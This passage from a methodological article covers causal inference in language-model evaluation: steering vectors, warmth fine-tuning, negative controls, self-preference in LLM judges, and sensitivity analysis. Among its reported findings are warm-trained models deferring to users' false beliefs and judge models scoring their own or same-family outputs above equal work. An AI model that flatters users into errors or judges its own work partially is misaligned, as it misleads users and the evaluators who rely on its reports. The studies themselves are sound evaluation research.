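|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 → 0.69 | 0.55 → −0.29 |
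| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 → 0.87 | 0.57 → about 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.55 → −0.11 |

A model that matched the human slopes exactly would still change several traits at once, so resembling people is not the standard an evaluator needs. Still, the errors imply large changes in other traits. Even if the human slopes averaged 0.3 in size, an error of 0.69 would mean the other traits moved by at least 0.39 standard deviations, on average, for each standard deviation of the target. If a trait that moved by 0.39 had an effect of 0.5 on the outcome, it would raise or lower the target's estimated effect by about 0.2.

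A prompt can mention the other traits and tell the model to hold them fixed. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated users in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. Changing only a user's appetite for risk also changed which colour of phone case the model chose for that user. They then added either a definite colour preference or a statement that the user had none. They did the same for a second pair of traits, time preference (how willing the user is to wait) and preferences about sound. They counted a colour or sound choice as affected if switching the user's risk or time preference moved its probability by more than 0.15.

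When the prompt stated a definite colour or sound preference, the switch affected the choice in at most 3.6% of 477 test scenarios covering both pairs, in each of five open-weight models. When the prompt explicitly stated no preference, the switch affected the choice in 37.7% to 76.3% of the scenarios. Risk preference could affect the choice even when a model correctly reported that the user had no colour preference. In simulated investment decisions, colour labels on the funds' brochures changed the estimated effect of risk preference by 25.5 percentage points.

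Assigning every persona the same definite value of the other trait therefore works better than asking for neutrality. The result resembles a controlled direct effect in mediation analysis and applies only at the chosen value. Fixing the other trait can also weaken the effect of the trait under study. When the prompt gave users one of the two opposite preferences, such as a liking for muted colours, Qwen3-32B kept only 82% of its usual response to the target trait. Ren and colleagues found a similar trade-off inside the models. When they blocked attention to the target trait's description while the model processed the options, the unwanted shifts fell by 72 to 88%, but the intended effect also weakened.

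### Removing one direction from another

With access to the activations, a researcher can try to clean a steering vector. Orthogonalising subtracts the part of the vector w that lies along an unwanted direction q of length 1:

w − (w · q) × q

The product w · q measures how far w extends along q. Orthogonalising subtracts the part of w that lies along q, which is the same operation as taking a residual in a regression. This tests whether the effect came from that part. Erasing applies the subtraction to the model's activations at every layer, so the model cannot represent anything along q. This tests whether the model can produce the effect without q.

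In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models towards taking risks, then measured the models' answers to questionnaires and their choices in two gambling games. In one game, the player turns over cards for a reward and risks hitting a losing card.

Steering directions built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed behaviour in none of 40. An evaluator who checked the steering only with a questionnaire could have wrongly concluded that it changed behaviour. Directions built from the model's own choices in the games had nearly the opposite effect, changing behaviour but rarely questionnaire answers. Only directions built from task instructions, such as an order to turn over as many cards as possible, often changed both.

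Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that the instructions worked partly through superficial cues. They built twelve directions for such cues, including large quantities and answer format, and orthogonalised the steering vectors against them. The instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18 to 47%), while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. Most of the loss came from the quantity cues. The instruction vectors had apparently made the models favour large numbers, which looks like risk-seeking in these games.

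Concluding that 68% of the original effect was spurious would be too strong. Turning over more cards is also how a player takes risks in the game, so removing "large quantity" may remove part of the trait, just as residualising an embedding can remove a confounder. Some of the remaining 32% may also come from cues nobody thought of.

An effect that survives orthogonalising may still depend on the removed directions. Vectors from descriptions of risk-loving people kept an average of 72% of their effect on questionnaires when the researchers removed one other family of directions at a time, but only 7% when they removed all the other families together. Directions can also be unrelated where the researcher adds them and still depend on each other later in the computation. The two kinds of behaviour-changing vectors kept 92% of their effects when the researchers orthogonalised them against each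 other. When the researchers instead erased the same directions from the activations, the instruction vectors kept 61% of their effect and the vectors built from the model's choices kept 40%.

An effect can disappear after a trait is erased even if it did not depend on that trait. Erasing the twelve cue directions eliminated the effect of steering on the questionnaires, while erasing twelve random directions left it intact. But erasing the cue directions also changed the answers of unsteered models, so it may simply have damaged the models' ability to answer with a number.

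### Training models to be warm

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small new dataset, is the least selective of the three interventions because it can alter any part of the model. For the warmth experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations and used GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies to be warmer while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the result.

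The original and warm models then answered the same questions. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The rise of 7.43 points mentioned earlier is a separate estimate, from a logistic regression that controls for differences between tasks and models. The gap between the warm and original models was 11 points when users also stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when they expressed emotion along with the false belief.

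Since only the training differed, these are causal effects of the training. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth was responsible by ruling out some other explanations. Adjusting for length made little difference to the effects. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and did about as well on general knowledge and mathematics exams, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge exam.

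The most important check was cold fine-tuning. The researchers had the same conversations rewritten in a direct, unemotional style and trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. Changes in the cold models' error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore did not by itself make the three models much worse. (For GPT-4o the comparison is less clean, because its cold version needed a lower learning rate.)

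Cold training still differs from warm training in more than warmth. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, attributed the errors to "warmth itself". The version in *Nature* attributes them to "warmth training itself" and acknowledges that the two styles may differ in other ways. The second wording is easier to defend because the researchers define warm language to include validating the user, so the training data probably taught some deference along with the friendly tone. The cold style might also have improved accuracy by encouraging directness, and that improvement could have hidden some general damage from fine-tuning.

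### A reply with a neutral control

A neutral control, trained on the same conversations with no change of tone, would reveal such damage. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

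| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 points without the warm tone and 5.9 points with it. Shi and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell because the training conversations differ from the test questions (distribution shift), not because of the warm tone.

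That conclusion is convincing for these models and tests, but it does not overturn the earlier experiment, which used about a tenth as many conversations and found no general damage from cold training in three larger models. The two studies disagree most about Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in both. Ibrahim and colleagues never trained a cold version of it, and it was also the model that lost general knowledge. Its increase in errors may well have had little to do with warmth.

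The reply also does little to challenge the larger effect, on users with false beliefs. The three models in its sycophancy test gave a non-sycophantic answer only 4 to 6% of the time before any training, so warmth could hardly have made them worse. General damage should raise errors whether or not the user states a belief, but the gap in errors between warm and original models was several points wider when users stated a false one. This suggests that warm training increased deference specifically, although a model that has become less sure of its facts might also defer more.

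Prompting provides further evidence because it changes no weights and so cannot cause forgetting. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the earlier study's warmth instructions, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that distribution shift explains everything. But a warmth prompt also has off-target effects. The same prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on mathematics problems from 39.0% to 64.6%, probably because its detailed instructions led the model to reason more.

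In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Warm training then did little harm to accuracy on most tests, but by one measure it also did little to make the models warmer. Empathy scores on a counselling benchmark rose by 0.14 and 0.09 points in two models and fell by 0.39 in the third, compared with gains of 0.81, 0.94 and 0.05 from the larger set of conversations. Other empathy scorers rated the warm models higher in most comparisons, so the training had some effect. Still, accuracy may have suffered less partly because the models' warmth increased less.

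The harm from warm training also depends on what accompanies the warmth in the data. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that ordinary warm fine-tuning made models easier to manipulate into producing harmful content. They reduced the problem by rewriting the user messages to be disagreeable and pairing them with warm but calming replies. In the rewritten data, warmth no longer always came with a pleasant user whom the model could go along with.

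The same idea could separate the effect of warmth from that of agreement. A researcher would write four versions of each training conversation, with a warm or neutral reply that either corrects the user or defers, and train one model on each version. Comparing warm and neutral models that both correct the user, or both defer, would estimate the effect of warmth. A fifth model trained on the unedited replies would measure the damage from fine-tuning itself.

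## Comparison groups that share the unmeasured confounder

An evaluator who can neither measure a confounder nor change the trait cleanly may still be able to find a comparison that the confounder affects equally, and subtract it. Epidemiologists call such a comparison a negative control. *Multiply Robust Causal Inference with Double Negative Control Adjustment* (2018) gives the example of studies on how a mother's exposure to something during pregnancy affects her child. Researchers also look at the father's exposure, which shares many of the same family circumstances but does not reach the fetus in the same way. If the child's health is as strongly associated with the father's exposure as with the mother's, those circumstances probably explain the association.

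### The assumption of equal exposure

Suppose a chatbot's warm replies contain errors 12 percentage points more often than its cold ones. Part of this gap may be due to question difficulty, which nobody has measured, because worried users ask harder questions and get warmer replies. The evaluator sends the same questions to a second bot that always writes in a neutral tone. The second bot's errors can depend on the difficulty of the questions but not on the first bot's warmth. If the second bot's error rate is 9 points higher on the questions that drew warm replies from the first bot than on those that drew cold ones, the estimated effect of warmth is 12 − 9 = 3 points.

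This subtraction is correct only if difficulty harms both bots equally. *Experiment-selector cross-validated targeted maximum likelihood estimator for hybrid RCT-external data studies* (2022) splits this assumption in two. The same unmeasured factors must affect both comparisons, and their effects must be the same size.

As an example where the sizes differ, suppose 60% of the questions with warm replies are hard, compared with 30% of the others, and a hard question raises the first bot's error rate by 30 points. Difficulty then contributes (0.6 − 0.3) × 30 = 9 points to the gap, and warmth contributes the other 3.

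| Extra errors on hard questions, second bot | Gap for the second bot | Estimated effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 9 | 3 (correct) |
| 20 points | 6 | 6 |
| 40 points | 12 | 0 |
| 50 points | 15 | −3 |

Warmth looks twice as harmful as it is if the second bot handles hard questions better than the first, and it can look harmless or even helpful if the second bot handles them worse. *A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects* (2018) warns that a single negative control is much better for detecting confounding than for measuring an effect. Here, any gap in the second bot's errors between the two sets of questions is a sign that the sets differ, even if subtracting that gap would not give the true effect of warmth.

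### Self-preference in LLM judges

Researchers have relied heavily on such comparisons to study self-preference, the tendency of an LLM judge to score its own outputs above equally good outputs from other models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported stronger self-preference in models better at recognising their own text, which suggested that judges favour an output because they wrote it.

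A judge may prefer its own answers for two less interesting reasons. The first is that a good judge may also write better answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. The second is that the judge may be guessing. A model that gets a question wrong will probably also struggle to judge answers to it, and if it guesses, it will often pick its own wrong answer.

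### Controlling for human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use the judge's scores for other models' outputs as the comparison group. A lenient judge is lenient with everyone, so leniency cancels. Differences in quality do not cancel, so the regression also controls for human scores:

judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ × (own output) + λ × (same family) + error

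Here "own output" and "same family" are each 1 or 0, and the full model also has a term for the quality being rated, such as helpfulness. The coefficient γ is the judge's self-preference, and λ is its preference for other models in its developer's family. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, a judge with no general leniency gives 0.40 to another model's output that people scored at 0.5, and 0.65 to its own output with the same human score.

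Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people rated each of the 5,364 outputs on six dimensions. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs too low. Claude and GPT judges also favoured outputs from other models in their own family. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.9 and 1, but about as large as the difference between the top models.

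Human scores are a noisy control, and the noise could produce an effect of that size. Agreement between the raters averaged 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If we treat this as the reliability of one rating, the average of three has a reliability of 0.54, and a judge whose outputs really are 0.05 better than the others would appear to have a self-preference of 0.023. The same error would make a weak model appear biased against its own outputs. This calculation may overstate the problem, since agreement statistics tend to be low when nearly all scores are high, and all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges outside the family.

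Controlling for human scores also cannot remove a difference in taste between the judge and people. If a judge likes a certain style more than people do and also writes in that style, γ will include the effect of the style. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked length, which made almost no difference, but they did not check every other feature of style.

### Comparing a judge with gold judges

Human ratings are expensive, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use three other models as "gold" judges. They define the DBG score as

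DBG = win rate the judge gives its own responses − win rate the gold judges give the same responses

Both terms concern the same responses, so quality should cancel. For example, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own responses a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B, slightly below the 54.5% given by the gold judges, so it underrated its own responses. Comparing Qwen's figure only with Llama's, which was 50.0%, would have suggested self-preference instead.

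The method assumes that the gold judges' biases are small or cancel out, but biases they share would not cancel out. In a check on 100 instructions, the judges gave one model a win rate of 66%, close to the human figure of 63%, but they agreed with people on only 74% of individual comparisons.

There is a more serious problem with comparing judges of unequal ability. Chen and colleagues found a DBG score of 41.7 points for the tiny Qwen2.5 0.5B and only 2.1 for the 14B version, and concluded that larger models have less self-preference. But a judge that tosses a coin gives itself a win rate of 50%. If its responses deserve to win 8.3% of the time, which is plausible for a tiny model competing with Llama 3.1 70B, its DBG score is also 41.7. The gold judges share the responses but not the small judge's inability to tell them apart. (The regression in *Play Favorites* partly allows for this,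 because a judge who guesses gets a β near 0.)

### Votes for another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, keep the judge the same and change the author. Their Evaluator Quality Baseline has three steps:

1. Find questions where the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer, according to an answer key or gold judges. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference.
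2. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and record the probability again.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first and average over questions.

In symbols, self-preference is the average of

s(own answer, reference) − s(other model's answer, reference)

where s is the probability of a vote for the first answer in the brackets. A judge that guesses on hard questions should guess in both cases, so the guessing cancels. Roytburg and colleagues applied this to four earlier studies, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. In the table, the fourth column follows from the other two figures that they report.

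| Judge | Test | Votes for own inferior answer | Votes for another's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AlpacaEval | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

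Qwen2.5 0.5B did vote almost at random. The larger Qwen models voted for their own inferior answers less often, but authorship affected their votes more. This reverses the relationship with size that Chen and colleagues reported, although the two measures aren't identical. The DBG score covers all responses, so if a judge undervalues its own good responses, that can offset a preference for its bad ones.

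Roytburg and colleagues conclude that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. This figure matches the unweighted average of the percentage reductions in 50 experiments, excluding the four on news summaries. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge favoured the other model's answer, and capping them at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. "Roughly 90%" is therefore a fair summary of a typical experiment, but it isn't a share of the total self-preference across all experiments. About half of the experiments still showed a significant preference.

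The baseline also shows only that authorship made little difference to most votes, not that uncertainty explains them. Some other evidence supports that explanation, since judges' votes were about as uncertain on other models' inferior answers as on their own, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two.

Equal exposure here means that the judge would be equally likely to pick either inferior answer if authorship had no effect. Two answers can both be worse than the reference while one is much better than the other, which might be why GPT-4 appears so strongly biased against its own news summaries. For questions with a definite answer, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got consistent results. This check helps because a judge whose own answer is B will vote for B whoever wrote it. It can't be applied to summaries,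 which have no definite answer to match. If a replacement comes from the judge's own model family, the subtraction also removes any preference for that family.

The baseline also changes the evidence on one proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason before voting. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they did this. When Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline, they found the benefit inconsistent, and Qwen models tended to favour themselves more after reasoning.

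### Current judges still favour their own answers

Most of the judges in those experiments are old and weak by the standards of late 2026. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight anonymous answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the average rank the other seven gave it, and all eight models did this to some extent.

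Guessing can't explain most of this. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answer at 4.5 on average. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers were second best in the overall ranking, with a mean rank of 3.37, so random ranking would have moved them down, yet Terra placed them 2.22 places higher than the other judges did. For the weakest model, Qwen 3.8 27B, the effect was only 0.32 places, and ranking at random about 13% of the time would raise its answers enough to produce it.

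The shift of 1.22 places is probably a little too high, because the outside judges were also contestants. A judge that moves its own answer up by one place pushes the other seven down by a seventh of a place on average. If all the judges do this equally, the true shift is 1.22 × 7/8 = 1.07 places.

Ansari and colleagues also had the judges score the answers from 0 to 5. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, but ranked them far higher. The choice of comparison matters because comparing scores between judges controls for the quality of the answers but not for how strict each judge is. Ranking avoids this problem, since even a strict judge has to put some answer first.

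These results fit the earlier baseline better than they appear to, because the preference that remained under that baseline was also larger in several of the more capable models. But a model can prefer its own answers without recognising them. It may write what it considers a good medical answer and then reward the same qualities as a judge. Without a completed review by physicians, we also can't tell whether Terra or the other judges ranked Terra's answers more accurately.

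### Family preference and quality

An evaluator who avoids self-judging may still have judges from the same family as the models they judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied this with 9,312 judgments by models from four families. No model judged its own outputs. They write the average support that judge family j gives candidate family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b + g

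where b is the general strength of the candidate family and g is the extra support from this particular judge family. A common way to measure family preference is to compare how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the other families. With four families, this gives 4/3 × (b + g), so strong families look biased. Comparing how different judges treat the *same* family gives 4/3 × g, and quality cancels.

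| Family | Support from own family's judge | Average support from other judges | Preference, same candidates | Preference, same judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

Qwen looks far more biased than Yi when we compare candidates, but the two look equally biased when we compare judges. Gemma (0.084) and Llama (0.034) also showed a preference. The average preference was 6.7 percentage points, and controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the comparisons did not reduce it.

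The better comparison still assumes that all judges are equally able to tell good answers from bad. Yi's judge gave its own family 0.497, about what random choice would give, so its apparent preference may come from failing to notice that Yi's answers were worse. That doesn't explain the results for the other three families, whose own judges gave them more than 0.5 and more than the other judges did.

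Familiar wording may be part of the reason. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to that judge, and adding predictability to the regression reduced the coefficient for family by 61%. Awuni and colleagues rightly do not interpret the 61% as the share caused by predictability, because a common cause could make a text both predictable and highly rated.

The strength of such preferences varies a lot by model family. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a small Gemma model overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points on the medical benchmark HealthBench, while Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves or their family.

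### What authorship labels do

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten current models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored all the sets on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had chosen each one. Seven of the ten scored their own sets higher on average. After controls for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge, the difference was 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

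This excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. With them included, the difference was 0.18. A different statistical model that kept all ten judges also showed no significant average preference but large variation between judges, so an average near zero doesn't mean every judge was impartial.

The researchers then told the judges that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", regardless of who had made it. The same set scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own. Its real author made no significant difference to the score. Most judges both raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's. Labels also changed scores for written research proposals. Proposals labelled as the judge's own got higher marks for novelty but lower marks for feasibility.

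Ansari and colleagues found nearly the opposite. When they revealed which model wrote each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Their labels gave the models' names, so a judge had to recognize "GPT-5.6 Terra" as its own name, whereas the label "your own" is unambiguous. The judges also saw eight answers side by side, which gave them more information than a label alone. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of label on the same task, so it is unclear which difference matters.

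### Paraphrase baselines in prompt audits

Bias audits often change one attribute in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and count how many answers change. The unmeasured confounder here is the model's sensitivity to wording, because models sometimes change their answers after trivial edits, such as replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) compares each edit to a prompt with a paraphrase of the same prompt that changes about the same share of its tokens. On 919 medical exam questions where gender should not matter, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers. Paraphrasing changed 14.1%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but significant difference. Matching the size of the edit matters because larger paraphrases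 change more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%.

Few of the published effects that Yang and colleagues re-examined clearly survived the comparison:

- *MedPerturb* had reported that gender and writing style influence medical triage by language models. Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two models. Only five were significant, all for exaggerated, emotional language in the smaller model. None of the gender tests was.
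- *Q-Pain* had found racial disparities in how GPT-2 recommended pain treatment. The replication found five significant differences between groups, but for four of them a paraphrase also had a significant effect.
- *DiscrimEval* had reported demographic bias in decisions such as approving a loan. None of its 14 comparisons survived in either of two Llama models, though the original result concerned Claude 2.0.

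Many of the 120 tests measure the same effect in different ways, so they represent fewer than 120 published findings. The method can also detect real bias. When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in professional biographies to female, two Qwen models became less likely to identify the person as a professor rather than a nurse, with the log-odds falling by about 0.5.

A result that doesn't exceed the baseline is limited evidence of fairness, because the changes can still favor one group. Suppose a paraphrase changes 14 of 100 answers, seven from yes to no and seven from no to yes. A gender swap also changes 14, but 12 go from yes to no and two from no to yes, so the number of yes answers falls by 10. In the *DiscrimEval* test, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a yes by an average of 1.00 in the larger Llama model, enough to move a probability from 50%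 to 73%. The significance tests measured how much the answers moved, not whether they moved in a consistent direction, so they do not rule out a consistent advantage for one group.

Equal exposure can fail in either direction. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the medical meaning makes the baseline too high and can hide a real effect. For many of the longest rewrites, including some in emotional language, the paraphrase changed less than the edit did. This makes the baseline too low, so the five significant results may be slightly exaggerated.

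A paraphrase baseline is still needed when randomness is removed from the model's answers. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds phrases about a patient's background to a prompt and makes the model always choose its most likely output, so chance can't explain a change in the answer. The change could still come from adding words, regardless of their meaning. Yang and colleagues found 14 combinations of edit, question and model in which answers changed more than random variation would explain, but in 12 of these the change did not exceed the paraphrase baseline.

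A control edit can also resemble the edit being tested more closely than a paraphrase does. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, changes a patient's gender and first name together. As a control, it changes only the name, to another associated with the same gender and racial group, such as "Keisha" to "Aaliyah". Both edits replace the name, so the model's sensitivity to names can affect both results, whereas it might not affect the result of a paraphrase elsewhere in the prompt.

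## How strong an omitted trait would have to be

When an evaluator can neither measure a confounder nor find a comparison that shares it, a sensitivity analysis can calculate how strong the confounder would have to be to overturn the result. This replaces a vague worry about missing factors with a specific claim about strength that people who know the data can dispute, though it doesn't correct the estimate.

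### The partial R² method

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, rewrite the omitted variable bias, b × d, so that it no longer depends on the units of a factor nobody has measured. Two shares describe the omitted factor:

- R²_D is the share of the trait's variance that the factor explains, out of what the measured controls leave unexplained.
- R²_Y is the share of the outcome's variance that the factor explains, out of what the trait and the controls leave unexplained.

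The size of the bias is then

standard error × √(df × R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D))

where df is the degrees of freedom, the number of replies minus the number of estimated coefficients. Regression software reports the standard error and df, so a reader can check a published result without the data. If several factors are missing, the formula gives an upper limit on their joint bias, even if they act non-linearly.

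Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 replies and regresses errors on warmth and two controls, which leaves 996 degrees of freedom. The coefficient on warmth is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.03, so t = 4. An omitted factor that explains 5% of the remaining variance in both warmth and errors would bias the coefficient by 0.05 and leave an effect of 0.07.

The robustness value (RV) is the strength at which such a factor, equally strong on both sides, would bring the estimate to zero. With f = t/√df, it is

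RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Here f² = 16/996 = 0.016, and the robustness value is 0.119. A factor that explains about 12% of the residual variance of both warmth and errors would remove the whole effect, and one that explains less than that of both could not. Making the estimate statistically insignificant takes only about 6%. (The robustness value that Lin and colleagues use for text representations is a related number on a different scale.)

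A high t value does not guarantee robustness. A t of 4 gives a robustness value of 33% with 100 replies but only 1.3% with 100,000. With that many replies, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant, and a weak confounder can produce one.

The number of replies is also misleading when the trait is fixed for each model. If 12 models write 1,000 replies each, a confounder only has to differ between the 12 models. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) handles such cases by using the average outcome of each group, which here is a model.

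### Whether such a trait is plausible

Explaining 12% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Measured traits often correlate more strongly than that. The omitted factor also doesn't need to be equally strong on both sides, and a closer relationship with warmth greatly reduces how much it has to explain of the errors:

| Correlation of omitted trait with warmth, after controls | Share of remaining error variance it must explain |
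|---|---|
| 0.13 | about 100% |
| 0.2 | 39% |
| 0.35 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 2.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.9% |

If an omitted trait correlates with warmth at 0.6, as agreement does in the worked example, it needs to explain only 2.9% to remove the effect. Agreement explains 17.6%. So anyone who suspects that even one trait like agreement is missing should not be persuaded by a t value of 4. The first row shows that if an evaluator had assigned warmth almost at random, so that nothing else could correlate with it as strongly as 0.13, no omitted factor could remove the effect.

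A high robustness value can also accompany an entirely false effect. In the worked example, leaving out agreement gives warmth a false effect of 0.30, and that estimate has a robustness value of 27%. The correlation of 0.87 that Shah and colleagues found between agreeableness and sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B has a robustness value of 80%. Even that value doesn't rule out confounding, because the persona description behind both scores could easily account for 80% of the variation in each.

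For this reason, Cinelli and Hazlett refuse to set a threshold. They say a robustness value of 15% may be reassuring when the researcher knows what determined the treatment, but is hard to call good news when nobody does. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) likewise notes that these methods usually require researchers to judge directly how much bias is plausible.

### Benchmarks from measured traits

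Comparing an omitted factor with a measured one is often easier than judging its strength directly. Cinelli and Hazlett's main example is a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people injured by attackers were more in favour of peace. The robustness value was 13.9%. The attackers bombed indiscriminately within each village but targeted women for sexual violence, so gender was arguably the strongest predictor of who was harmed. An omitted factor as strong as gender would explain 1% of the remaining variance in injury and at most 12% of the remaining variance in attitudes. It would lower the estimated effect of injury on attitudes by 23%, and one three times as strong would lower it by 68%.

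Reading a benchmark straight from the regression output can be misleading. Cinelli and Hazlett simulate a treatment that has no effect. An omitted factor is independent of a measured control and influences the treatment and the outcome exactly as the control does. The regression gives a false effect of 0.5. An analyst who correctly assumes that the omitted factor resembles the control, and uses the control's observed strength for it, will conclude that an effect of 0.31 would remain after adjusting for the omitted factor.

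There are two reasons for this mistake. First, the control has already explained part of the treatment's variance, so an equally strong unmeasured factor explains a larger share of the remaining variance (50% instead of 33%). Second, the treatment is a collider between the two factors, so holding it fixed makes them negatively related, which hides part of the control's influence on the outcome. The control appears to explain 10% of the remaining variance in the outcome, while the equally strong unmeasured factor explains 33%.

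The formal version of the benchmark corrects for both. For the treatment side, if a control explains a share R² of the trait, an omitted factor k times as strong explains

k × R² / (1 − R²)

of the remainder. Suppose agreement is one of the controls in the t = 4 example and has a correlation of 0.6 with warmth. Leaving the other control aside, a second trait that is just as closely related to warmth, but unrelated to agreement, would explain 0.36/0.64 = 56% of the remaining variance in warmth. It would need to explain only 1.2% of the remaining variance in errors to remove the effect.

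Even a correct benchmark depends on which traits the evaluator measured. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats a warning from this literature that the bias from measured factors need not indicate the bias from unmeasured ones. This is a serious problem for language model evaluations, because the traits that are easy to score, such as length and the number of bullet points, may not matter most. If an evaluator measured only weak confounders, an omitted trait three times as strong as any of them could still be weak. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that using weak covariates makes the bounds look better, and ask researchers to justify their choice of covariates.

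### The E-value for risk ratios

When the outcome is yes or no, researchers often report a risk ratio, which is the outcome's rate with the trait divided by its rate without it. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding's E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an omitted factor would need to have with both the trait and the outcome to explain the result away:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the log from the discussion of embeddings, 34% of warm replies and 16% of cold ones contained an error. The risk ratio is 2.13, so the E-value is 2.13 + √(2.13 × 1.13) = 3.7. Warmth had no effect in that log. Agreement with the user was related strongly enough to both warmth and errors to produce the whole gap, even though an epidemiologist might find an E-value of 3.7 reassuring. Warm replies were four times as likely as cold ones to agree (80% against 20%), and replies that agreed were four times as likely to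 contain an error as those that didn't (40% against 10%).

The E-value also depends on how the analyst codes the outcome. If the analyst counts correct replies instead of errors, the rates are 84% and 66%, the risk ratio is 1.27 and the E-value is 1.9. Logistic regression produces odds ratios instead of risk ratios. According to *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, an odds ratio can replace the risk ratio only if the outcome is rare (under 15%), and otherwise the analyst should take its square root first. The odds ratio in the log is 2.7. Taking its square root first gives an E-value that is also 2.7, while using the odds ratio directly would give 4.9.

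Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) report E-values in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* for ten language models that answered questions such as which of two rivers is longer. The models favoured the entity in a certain position in the prompt, the more popular entity, and the one whose name is closer in meaning to words like "longest". The E-value for position was 3.28 in Qwen3 1.7B, while those for popularity and word association were about 1.1 to 1.6.

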